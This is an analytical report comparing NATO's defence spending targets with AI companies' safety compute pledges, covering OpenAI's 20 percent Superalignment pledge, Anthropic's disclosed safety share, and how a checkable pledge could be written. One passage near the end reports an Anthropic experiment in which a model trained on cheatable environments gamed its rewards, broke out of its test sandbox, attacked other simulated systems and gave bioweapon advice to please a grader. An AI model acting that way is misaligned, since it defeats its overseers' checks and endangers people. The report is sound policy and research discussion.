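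Construction therefore cannot have added much to Italy's figures for 2026, whatever the government decided to count. Before the Ankara summit in July, Reuters' *Analysis-NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni would announce core and broader spending of 2.8 percent of GDP, about 0.71 points more than in 2025. Most of the increase would come from domestic security, such as police duties.

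NATO puts Italy's core spending for 2026 at 2.1 percent, which leaves 0.7 percent of the 2.8 percent total for the broader category. That 0.7 percent almost exactly equals the announced increase, so the comparison seems to be between core spending alone in 2025 and both categories together in 2026. Perrone's *NATO spending* reports a claim that 2.8 percent is almost double the 2024 figure. This claim probably rests on a similar comparison, since NATO lists Italian core spending at 1.50 percent in 2024. Core spending alone rises by about 40 percent between 2024 and 2026.

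### Where aid to Ukraine counts

The Hague declaration says that allies will include "direct contributions towards Ukraine's defence and its defence industry" when they calculate their defence spending. The definition NATO published a year later appears to contradict this, because it counts aid to a partner country only if the aid goes through an approved trust fund that NATO manages. It excludes direct military aid, as well as money sent through other international organisations or by ministries other than defence.

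The two texts are compatible if they concern different totals. The definition governs core spending, to which the 3.5 percent applies, while the sentence about Ukraine follows both categories without specifying either. On this reading, a government that sends artillery directly to Kyiv may count it towards the five percent, but only in the broader 1.5 percent category, whereas a payment into an approved trust fund counts as core spending. Anderson and MacDonald also place direct aid in the broader category.

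Neither text says this outright, and Szymański read the declaration differently the day after the summit. He took it to confirm that allies could keep counting military aid as defence spending, and mentioned the 1.5 percent only in connection with investment in Ukraine's arms industry. Under the 2026 definition, his reading is hard to defend for the core category unless NATO allows unpublished exceptions.

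At Ankara, allies pledged 70 billion euros in military equipment, assistance and training for Ukraine in 2026, according to NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*. European allies and Canada now provide most of this support. If they paid for all of it, they would spend roughly a quarter of a percent of their combined GDP, or about a sixth of the broader category.

The declaration includes aid to encourage it, but the ceiling weakens that incentive. An ally that already reports 1.5 percent on roads, networks and civil defence gets no further credit for sending more weapons directly.

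### Seventeen allies at 1.5 percent, five at 3.5

By July 2026, many governments had reached that ceiling. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) predicted that 17 allies would meet the 1.5 percent guideline that year and that five would meet the 3.5 percent guideline for core spending: Lithuania (5.33 percent), Estonia (5.11), Latvia (4.92), Poland (4.68) and Greece (3.65). Lithuania and Estonia pass five percent on core spending alone. The United States, which asked for the higher target, is at 3.17 percent, below the core guideline.

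Existing spending probably explains most of the difference between 17 and five. Between 2014 and 2025 the European allies and Canada raised their combined core spending from 1.4 to 2.3 percent of GDP, a gain of 0.9 percentage points in 11 years that included the response to a major war. The 17 governments are very unlikely to have created new programmes worth 1.5 percent of GDP in a single year, so most of these programmes must already have been running.

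Szymański had expected this, predicting that the second part would be easier for the Nordic countries, which have advanced civil defence; for eastern allies building roads and railways with military uses; and for Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium, which support American forces on their territory. Some of the 17 may still have increased their actual spending, for instance from 1.3 to 1.5 percent.

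NATO does not publish figures for the 1.5 percent by country, so how much of the spending is new remains unknown. The International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, noted in July that NATO's tables leave out progress on the 1.5 percent. NATO gives the number of allies but not their names, what they count, or what they spent on the same things before 2025. Journalists therefore cannot compare published tables as they did for Czech core spending.

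Some governments volunteer their own spending figures. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, said at Ankara that his country was investing almost seven percent of GDP, with 5.4 percent going to core defence and 1.5 percent to the broader category. His figure for core defence is higher than NATO's estimate.

After the summit, Rutte said that total defence and security spending was already "around 4%" of GDP, according to NATO (2026). Donmez (2026), in *NATO defense spending projected to top $1.8T in 2026*, gives a projected core average of 2.86 percent for the whole alliance, so the broader category would have to account for about 1.1 percentage points. If Rutte meant only the European allies and Canada, whose core spending is about 2.5 percent, it would account for about 1.5. In both cases, the four percent is not comparable with the figures for earlier years, which covered only core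 spending, so the alliance did not move most of the way from two percent to five in a single year.

### Was it wise to split the target?

If Rutte had asked for five percent under the NATO definition alone, most of the larger European governments would probably have refused, or signed without intending to comply. Those that signed would also have had good reason to demand a wider definition that counted roads, police and power grids as defence. A wider definition would have made new figures harder to compare with those published since 1963, when NATO began basing its tables on a common definition.

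The split lets governments report these items, such as railways, in the second category and lets NATO refuse to count them in the first. The 2026 review suggests that this worked, at least for core spending, since NATO rejected most of Czechia's claims from outside the defence ministry. The core goal is also demanding. Anderson and MacDonald calculate that meeting it across the alliance would raise spending by 63 percent after inflation.

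The case against the split is that governments publicly promised five percent, but part of that figure required little change in what they did. Anderson and MacDonald say the second category is open to a tremendous amount of interpretation, "perhaps knowingly so". Brookings' *Europe's difficult trade-off between military and welfare spending* warns that countries with weak finances may disguise already planned expenditure as military spending, and gives the Messina bridge as an example. It adds that American tariffs make this more tempting because they weaken the budgets that Washington wants to fund more defence.

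On balance, the split looks better than a single five percent target, provided people keep the two parts separate. Italy's 2.8 percent and Rutte's "around 4%" combine them. Publishing each ally's broader spending alongside the same items for 2024 would remove most of the problem. Some allies may not have asked for this because it would also show how little they had changed their spending.

### Spain's exemption

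Spain would not accept even the divided target. Before the summit, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced that it would not spend five percent and said it could meet its NATO commitments with 2.1 percent. CSIS reports that Spain agreed with NATO on an exemption from the target.

The declaration mentions no exemption for Spain, so someone who read only that text would assume that all 32 members had made the same promise. Anderson and MacDonald suggest that the wording helped Spain endorse the text. The spending pledge uses "Allies commit" where other passages use "we", which arguably let Spain agree to it without including itself.

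Sánchez's argument deserves more attention than it got. The declaration says that core spending is meant to pay for the Capability Targets. If Spain could supply its assigned forces for 2.1 percent of GDP, the remaining 1.4 points would serve no purpose that NATO has stated. But the targets are secret and Spain would be judging its own needs, so his claim is as hard to check as the earlier claim that two percent would buy everything NATO lacked. Free-riding theory also gives a reason to doubt it, because Spain is far from Russia and benefits from the forces that Poland and Germany pay for.

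Reuters reported in July 2026 that Spain's government was still refusing to go above 2.1 percent and planned to direct much of its new money to technologies with civilian uses. Anderson and MacDonald also doubted that Italy, Türkiye, Canada and perhaps France would reach 3.5 percent. Unlike Spain, which has made its position public, none of these countries asked for an exemption.

### Threats, budgets and the position in November 2026

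The declaration provides no penalties, but the United States has begun to threaten them. In June 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told his NATO colleagues that American "annual NATO dues" would be "contingent on other countries meeting their defense spending targets". CSIS thinks he may have meant the American contribution to NATO's common budgets, which totalled about 4.6 billion euros in 2025. The United States pays 14.9 percent of that, or almost 700 million euros, which allies could replace fairly easily.

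Hegseth also announced a six-month review of American forces and bases in Europe, which was more serious because Europeans could not quickly replace the troops. But Dawn's *Hegseth hails defence progress by Nato allies, says some must 'do more'* (2026) describes his tone at the same meeting as conciliatory. The deadline for the new target is 2035, so no country has missed it yet, and for now Washington can punish only the lack of a credible path towards it.

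The allies differ widely by that standard. Germany has exempted defence from its strict borrowing limits and plans to double spending to more than 200 billion euros a year by 2030. Britain announced an extra 15 billion pounds shortly before the Ankara summit, but a third of it was unfunded, and critics complained that the plan gave no date for reaching even three percent. France aims for 2.5 percent by the end of the decade while trying to shrink its deficit. Italy has one of Europe's largest debts and an election in 2027.

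An ally raising its spending in a straight line from 2.0 percent of GDP in 2025 to 3.5 percent in 2035 would spend 2.15 percent in 2026. The International Centre for Defence and Security counts ten allies that will spend only slightly more than two percent this year. A senior NATO official told Reuters that countries that "keep on bumping along at 2%" were not on the credible path.

Janes expects core spending by the allies other than the United States to average only 2.5 percent of GDP in 2030, barely above its figure of 2.4 percent for 2026. To meet the pledge, the average would then have to rise by a full percentage point in the last five years, when borrowing costs more than it did before 2022 and governments have other demands to meet. Spending also rose late under the Wales pledge, but the sum needed then was much smaller.

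Doubts about the target may also make it harder to meet. Ana Boata, an economist at the insurer Allianz Trade, told Reuters that European arms companies were hesitant to expand because the five percent target "can change any time" after Trump. Without new factories, more of the money will go on higher prices, and waiting lists will get longer.

The leaders' declaration at Ankara said allies were "delivering on The Hague defence commitment", but it did not repeat the five percent target, the two categories or the deadline. Instead, it cited an increase in core spending of more than 139 billion dollars in 2025. That figure is nominal, and at 2021 prices the increase is about 90 billion.

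On 23 November Rutte returned to the subject before the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a body of legislators from member countries. EFE reported that he praised the allies that would pass the target this year and urged the rest to reach five percent by 2035 at the latest, ideally sooner. He said everyone must at least have a credible route there. The allies had agreed 17 months earlier to submit plans showing such a route.

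## Percentage pledges for AI safety, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI made the best-known percentage pledge in AI on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Alignment means making an AI system follow human intent, and a superintelligence is a hypothetical AI much smarter than any person.

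OpenAI set up a team for the work, called Superalignment, under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. They hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years by building an automated researcher roughly as good as a human one, then running it on vast amounts of compute to do the rest. The plan needed a large allocation of chips, so the 20 percent was central to it.

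The purpose was narrow. OpenAI listed its work on misuse, bias, disinformation and the safety of current models as separate, existing efforts. It was vaguer about who would get the compute. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute.

### A fixed amount of a growing total

The words "secured to date" mean that the pledge was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. As OpenAI acquired more chips, the promised amount stayed the same and became a smaller share of the total.

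OpenAI also gave no schedule. In the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. The team did not know whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

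The table shows how much this matters, assuming OpenAI's total compute triples every year from 100 units in the first year.

| Year of the pledge | Total compute | Share if safety gets 20 units a year (percent) | Share if safety gets 5 units a year (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| All four | 4,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

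A pledge that sounds like a fifth of OpenAI's compute would thus come to 80 units, or 2 percent of the company's four-year total. At 5 units a year, it would come to 20 units, or 0.5 percent. Twenty percent of each year's total would have been 800 units.

Tripling is a plausible assumption. Anthropic, a rival developer founded by former OpenAI staff, increased its spending on compute and infrastructure from 2.33 billion dollars in the first half of 2025 to 8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If Anthropic had pledged 20 percent of the 2025 sum to safety, that amount would have been about 5 percent of its spending a year later.

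One advantage of a fixed base is that a company knows what it already has and can hand over the pledged share at once, without guessing how fast it will grow. Twenty percent of OpenAI's chips in July 2023 would have been a very large allocation for a team that never grew much beyond 25 people, if the team had received it then.

### What the Superalignment team received

According to the half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn, the team never came close to getting 20 percent. OpenAI divided its compute among teams every quarter, and Superalignment's regular share was far smaller than the pledge implied. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published experiments in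 December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only person with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. OpenAI's four-year public promise either depended on one executive's standing inside the company, if the five are right, or was made without any arrangement to deliver it, if the sixth is right.

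Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His is the only named account that supports the claim of a shortage, and he did not say how large the shortage was. Kahn's other sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, which OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back from former employees who criticised it. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. More safety researchers left that summer, and by late August Fortune (2024) listed eight further departures, including the cofounder John Schulman.

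A more precise figure came out in 2026, in Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. The team reportedly got only around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. The summary does not specify what total this is a percentage of. If it is the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, the team received between a twentieth and a tenth of a 20 percent allocation, well short even of 5 percent a year. The old hardware widens the shortfall, because an old chip does less work in an hour than a new one, and a count of chips or hours does not reflect that difference.

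Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI defended the reorganisation by saying it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them separate. There is a reasonable case for this, since alignment methods have to work on the models that the rest of the company is building. But once the team had no budget of its own, even people inside OpenAI found it harder to tell whether the company was keeping the promise.

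### How OpenAI restated the promise

In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it still planned to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024). They asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking if it did, and to give the actual percentage if it did not. The senators left out the pledge's words "secured to date", which turned a fixed amount into a share of whatever computing resources OpenAI had. They also asked about AI safety in general, although the pledge concerned superintelligence.

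According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would uphold its promise of 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon wrote of resources that OpenAI "had secured", so he kept the old base. He added that the company had always meant the commitment for safety work in general and not for one team. In a post reproduced by NDTV, Altman wrote more loosely of committing "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company" and gave no date for the base.

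The 2023 announcement supports Kwon's account of who would do the work, since it said that many teams would contribute, but not his account of its purpose. "Safety efforts across the entire company" can include testing ChatGPT and blocking misuse. OpenAI had described that work as separate from the pledge, so counting it towards the 20 percent would be reclassification.

By answering yes, OpenAI also avoided the senators' request for a number, which applied only if it was not keeping the pledge.

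OpenAI has not yet missed its deadline, because the four years run until July 2027, and it could still deliver all the promised compute in the last year. If its compute has tripled annually, even the larger total of 80 units would take only 3 percent of that year's supply. Delivering it all in the last year would satisfy the wording of the pledge, though hardly anyone who read it in 2023 expected that.

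The compute pledge is one of several OpenAI commitments that weakened. Tech Brew reports that Dario Amodei, then a safety lead at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, had pushed for a charter clause committing the company to stop competing with a rival that was closer to building advanced AI safely, and to help that rival instead. When Microsoft invested in 2019, Amodei found that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger. OpenAI has since closed most of its safety teams. Altman told the New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", a description that could cover almost any work.

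Some of this evidence comes from people with a grievance or a competing interest. Amodei runs a rival company, and Sutskever tried to remove Altman. But their papers are not the only evidence that compute was scarce, since Kahn's sources and Leike described the shortage two years earlier.

### The call for one third

In October 2023, 25 researchers proposed a much larger share, calculated on a different base. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, one day before Kahn's article appeared.

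"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argues that AI safety research is neglected. It cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, while investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. The paper argues that more computing power alone will not solve the open safety problems, and that they are unlikely to disappear as models improve. Since few people have worked on many of them, more research could produce results. The paper also argues that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early.

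This is a good case for spending more, but it does not show that the share should be one third. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate what the research would cost, and they acknowledge that technical work may not solve the problems in time. In the Science version they describe a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", meaning work to make models more powerful. That description is generous if the rest of the budget goes to capabilities, because safety would then get half as much. The two amounts are equal only if another third goes to something else.

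The base suits the purpose better than OpenAI's does. A share of the R&D budget grows when the budget grows, so a company cannot outgrow its promise. The list of eligible work is wide, however. It includes:

- overseeing AI systems and keeping them honest
- making them behave reliably in new situations
- understanding their inner workings
- reducing bias and reflecting the values of different populations
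- testing for dangerous capabilities and for alignment
- assessing risks and building defences against misuse.

Any developer already pays for some of the work on this list because customers want reliable products, so a company that read the list liberally could report a respectable share without changing anything. The Science version sets no date for reaching a third and no procedure for checking the figure. It asks governments to require audits and reporting from AI developers on models and risks, but not on budgets.

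Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, made a similar call the same month. They asked leading developers to commit a third of their AI R&D to safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion.

No major developer or government appears to have adopted the one-third figure. The voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, the same month as OpenAI's pledge, included research on the risks of AI but set no percentage. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) names only OpenAI's pledge and the one-third proposal as precedents for reserving resources for safety.

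### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee that work, and how the company divides its compute. Safety work used about 6 percent of the compute for AI research in a sample week, according to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the week as 13 to 20 July.

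News outlets disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. Soni describes it as the safety share of research that AI itself carried out, which would mean that Anthropic's AI systems devote a larger share of their research to safety than its human researchers do. EconoTimes takes it to be AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which has nothing to do with safety. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report by Ghaffary, gives a range of 6 to 12 percent depending on the type of research. Most coverage supports Soni's reading, but the 6 percent is the safer number to use.

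Ghaffary also says the compute went to "safety monitoring", whereas Soni calls it safety work. The difference could be large. In August, about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and the company screened every action before an agent took it. If that screening counts as safety, the safety share will rise as Anthropic uses more agents, even if the company does no more research into making future models safe.

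Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate in money. Tom's Hardware used the filing Anthropic made with the US financial regulator, in preparation for selling shares to the public, to estimate how the company divided its compute spending in the first half of 2026.

| Use of compute | Million dollars | Share of total (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 2,380 | 27 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 640 | 7 |
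| Training, research and internal use, at least | 5,930 | 66 |
| Total | 8,950 | 100 |

If 6 percent of the $5.93 billion in the third row went to safety, that was about $360 million in six months, or 4 percent of all compute spending. One third of the $5.93 billion would have been nearly $2 billion. The estimate is uncertain because it applies data from one week in July to the previous six months, and because the total may include the company's own use of Claude for ordinary office work. It also excludes salaries.

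The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports, based on Reuters' reading of a draft of the filing, that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research. The company told investors that this research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled staff, and that its returns are unclear. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the final document plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, the company will let in outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

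The 6 percent is a measurement, not a promise, so none of this breaks a pledge about the safety share. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down together, but that expectation sets no minimum for its safety share.

### Why outsiders cannot calculate a safety share

There is no reliable figure for what the AI industry spends on safety, and no sound way to rank companies by it. A company's total spending is often easier to find than the part that goes to safety. Publicly traded companies have to report their costs, but accounting rules sort them under headings such as research or marketing, not safety.

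Monitoring chips would not help much either. Gan cites research showing that outsiders can detect and count compute, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. But they cannot easily tell what the work is for. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully certainly makes it a better product and may also make it less dangerous.

Every company therefore needs a rule for mixed work, and the choice of rule can determine the percentage it reports. Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capabilities equally, and called this conservative. Suppose that a company spends 6 percent of its research compute purely on safety and another 10 percent on mixed projects. It would report 6 percent under Anthropic's rule and 16 percent if it counted all mixed work as safety. Anthropic's own 6 percent figure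 doesn't show how much mixed work it has, so nobody can convert the figure to another company's method.

A company's safety share also depends on which resource is counted. Some safety work, such as writing tests for dangerous capabilities, may need many people and few chips, so a company's share of safety staff could be much larger than its share of compute. The estimate that Bengio and colleagues cite counts publications, which is a poor measure of either because companies leave much of their research unpublished. A single week is also a poor sample, because one large training run would lower safety's share of compute even if the safety teams worked as usual.

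Access to internal records would solve part of the problem. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor these figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. They could check which projects Anthropic counts as safety. The day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI systems, starting with six. Those reports may be more informative about danger than any budget figure, but they don't show whether OpenAI is keeping its 20 percent pledge.

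### Proposals for a required minimum

The newest proposals would make a safety share compulsory. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed that developers reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can see. The proposal would also limit which models companies may use for research and set a monthly ceiling on risk. Amodei has argued for slowing development and using the time for safety research, but without proposing a fixed percentage.

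Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model of what such a minimum would achieve. A company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, starting from 50, 5 and 45 percent. He assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company also learns by studying the models it has released, and that the other half has diminishing returns. The speed of learning, relative to the starting point, is then

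y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5)

where s is the percentage of all compute that goes to safety. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth. Raising it to 20 percent speeds it up by half, and raising it to a third by about 80 percent. On these assumptions a large pledge buys much less than a proportional gain, though it may still be worth having.

In Gan's main scenario, the company takes compute from customers and uses much of it for safety early on. The probability that people lose control of AI falls from 75 to 51 percent or, with a lower starting risk, from 25 to 14 percent. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to fit another judgement in that example, that a much more cautious approach would reduce the risk to 40 percent, so the results are not forecasts.

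His result on timing depends less on the exact probabilities. Safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage, so under his main assumptions a company should spend proportionally more on safety at the start. OpenAI's pledge instead allowed most of the compute to arrive in the fourth year.

Gan also considers where the compute for safety should come from, which neither OpenAI nor Bengio and colleagues specified. Taking it from capability research delays better models and also delays when the company can turn its research chips over to customers. If customers could use all of those chips, then in Gan's model it is better to take the compute from customers, unless research already uses more than about 64 percent of the total. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. A company like that loses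 less if it expands safety work by cutting capability research.

In most of Gan's tests, a regulator loses little by fixing a constant share before knowing how productive safety research will be. The loss is larger when safety research also speeds up capabilities, because the required share then funds some of the progress it is supposed to make safer. The AI Futures Project accepts that legitimate safety research can speed up capabilities.

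## How far the defence record applies to AI safety pledges

A compulsory minimum for AI safety spending would need an agreed definition of what counts and someone with enough access to check the amounts. NATO has spent decades working on both. AI has few precedents of its own, so applying the defence record to it relies largely on inference. The AI case shares most of the features that gave NATO trouble, and AI developers lack several that helped it.

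### Shared benefits, vague edges and self-reporting

A developer that does safety research supplies all the money, chips and time itself. Its rivals can use whatever it publishes, and everyone gains if fewer AI systems go wrong. Olson and Zeckhauser described the same temptation to free ride among NATO members, so developers are likely to spend too little on safety.

The temptation to underspend is probably stronger in AI than in defence. When one ally buys air defences, much of the benefit goes to other allies, who can complain at NATO meetings about members that buy none. Most of the benefit of safer AI models goes to people outside the industry, so developers would still spend less than the public would want even if they all took full account of one another's interests.

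Safety spending is also harder to define than defence spending. AI developers have no common definition, and even NATO, which has had one since 1963, has argued with the Czech government over whether motorways count. Results are hard to measure too. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist. Reported safety shares are therefore likely to be more inflated than reported defence shares.

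A defence ministry reports its own spending, but NATO takes the GDP figure from international bodies. An AI developer would report both its safety spending and the research budget it is measured against, so it could raise the percentage by leaving costs such as chips out of the budget.

NATO does not need Czechia's permission to publish a lower defence spending figure than the Czech government's own, whereas outsiders often examine AI companies on the companies' terms. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR disclosed these terms itself, and there is no sign that OpenAI changed the findings.

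### Competition, products and growth

Allies publish their defence budgets, and NATO's staff and the other governments review each country's return. AI developers disclose much less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as "systemically opaque" about several matters, including the computing power used for training. A shortfall that took NATO about six months to confirm could stay hidden for years at an AI company, or come out only when former employees talk to journalists, as happened with OpenAI's pledge.

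Companies have a commercial reason for this secrecy, because a detailed research budget would show rivals what they are working on. NATO allies have less to hide from one another and generally want one another to be strong. Competition also makes the promise harder for companies to keep, because a developer that moves a fifth of its chips to safety may fall behind one that does not. A NATO member does not fall behind its allies in this way when it spends more on defence. Secrecy and competition both make compliance less likely than in NATO. Checking compliance would be a little easier, since there are few leading developers and an inspector would have perhaps six returns to read instead of 32.

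Much safety work also improves products. Sandler and Forbes argued that allies pay more willingly for defence that benefits them directly, and developers are probably likewise more willing to pay for safety work that customers want. A pledge that counts such work is easier to keep but adds less, because the company would have done much of the work anyway.

Anthropic's repairs to its training in spring 2026 are a good example of mixed work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems with its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that reward a model for doing well. Some tasks were broken, and others let the model earn rewards by cheating. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of those in use. A product manager would also want to fix broken tasks, since a model learns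 little from them.

The repairs also seem to matter for safety. To see what happens without them, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where it knew models had cheated or could cheat. In simulated tests, this model broke out of its isolated test system and attacked other simulated systems. It also gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy an automated grader. Several of the company's public models behaved less badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. Anthropic ran this experiment on its own models, but it gives a reasonable case for counting at least some of the repair work as safety.

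Other safety work makes products worse. The AI Index cites research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy. Companies have the least commercial reason to pay for this work, so a pledge could add the most here, provided companies cannot meet the target by counting easier items.

The last difference is that a developer's research budget can grow much faster than a country's economy. Since 2022 the European allies and Canada have raised defence spending by about 14 percent a year after inflation. Their economies grew much more slowly, so defence spending rose as a share of GDP. If a developer spends 8 percent of its research budget on safety, and the budget triples in a year while safety spending rises by 14 percent, the safety share falls to 3 percent.

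Fast growth makes a share of an AI developer's current budget much harder to maintain than a share of GDP. It can also make a developer look worse than it is, because its safety spending may double while the share it reports falls. The share is also harder to forecast. Lithuania missed two percent in 2021 because of a modest revision to its GDP, and a research budget can change far more than that between the plan and the final accounts.

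### One budget and three percentages

A hypothetical company illustrates how much the definition of safety spending matters. It has a research budget of 10 billion dollars, has pledged 20 percent of it to safety, and reports spending 2.1 billion. The table lists the items it counted and shows which would count under three possible definitions.

| Item | Billion dollars | Broad definition | Middle definition | Narrow definition |
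|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 0.8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Information security | 0.5 | yes | yes | no |
| Routine preference training | 0.5 | yes | no | no |
| Content moderation | 0.3 | yes | no | no |
| Total counted | | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Share of research budget (percent) | | 21 | 13 | 8 |

The company can announce that it has beaten its target, while a critic who agrees with it on every payment can say that it has delivered two fifths of what it promised.

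There is a case for counting each of the doubtful items as safety spending. Preference training, which adjusts a model to people's ratings of its answers, can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. But companies routinely use it to make answers more helpful, and none could sell a chatbot without it. Information security keeps thieves from taking a model and removing its safeguards, but it also protects trade secrets, which any company would do. Content moderation stops some misuse of current products but contributes little to understanding future models.

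The middle definition is the most debatable. If it included preference training and excluded security, the share would still be 13 percent, so two developers could report the same figure for quite different work.

The company may also have used the wrong base. Many firms would fund security and content moderation from operating budgets rather than research budgets. If this company did, the 10 billion dollars it divided by excludes 0.8 billion of the spending it counted as safety. Adding that money to the base gives 2.1 / 10.8, or 19.4 percent, so the company would have missed its target even under the broad definition.

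The company's total under the broad definition of safety spending is more than two and a half times its total under the narrow one, a far wider gap than those NATO has dealt with. Fiala's claim for Czechia's defence spending in 2025, for example, was about 9 percent higher than the amount NATO accepted.

### What a checkable pledge would have to say

The base for the percentage should be everything the company actually spent on research that year, including chips and salaries, plus any other budget that funds its safety work. If the base were fixed on the day of signing, as in OpenAI's pledge, the pledged amount would become a smaller share of the company's spending as the company grew.

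The definition of eligible work needs a rule for mixed projects, and NATO's rule is a sensible model. A government that strengthens a bridge for tanks may count only the extra cost. If 50 million of the 500 million dollars for preference training went on teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, the company would count only that 50 million. Together with its safety research, that gives 8.5 percent. The extra cost is often hard to isolate in software. In doubtful cases, Anthropic's practice of counting equally mixed work as capability research is the safer default.

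A floor for core work would keep the broader items from crowding it out. NATO did this in 2025, when it capped spending on roads and civil preparedness at 1.5 percent of GDP. Suppose the company promised at least 12 percent for safety research and allowed up to 8 percent for everything else. If it reported 21 percent, with 8 percent for research and 13 percent for other items, only 8 of those 13 percentage points would count. Its total would be 16 percent, and it would miss both the floor and the overall target.

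The pledge would also need a minimum in dollars, because a company could meet a percentage target while cutting safety spending, as Greece met the two percent guideline while cutting its forces' funding. If investors lost interest in AI and the research budget fell to $6 billion, the company could cut its safety spending under the middle definition from $1.3 billion to $1.2 billion, and safety's share of the budget would still rise from 13 to 20 percent.

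The yearly path is harder to follow than it looks. The table is based on a company that is assumed to start from the narrow 8 percent, add 3 percentage points a year, and double its research budget annually, which is slower than Anthropic's compute spending has grown recently.

| Year | Research budget (billion dollars) | Promised share (percent) | Safety research (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
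| Start | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 20 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 40 | 14 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 80 | 17 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 160 | 20 | 32.0 |

Safety research would have to grow 40-fold in four years, and even keeping its share at 8 percent would require a 16-fold increase. Ian Anthony of SIPRI expected waste if Germany even doubled its defence budget. A company can buy chips quickly, but it cannot find 40 times as many good safety researchers, so it would probably spend much of the money on whatever it could most easily label as safety. A lower target with a strict definition of safety spending therefore looks better than a high one with a loose definition.

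Auditors should check actual spending, because leaders at the 2024 Washington summit celebrated estimates that later proved wrong. The company should then publish the amount for each item, with the previous year's figures under the same definition, because this comparison is the simplest protection against reclassification. Britain's defence ministry refused to do this after it began counting more items as defence spending in 2015.

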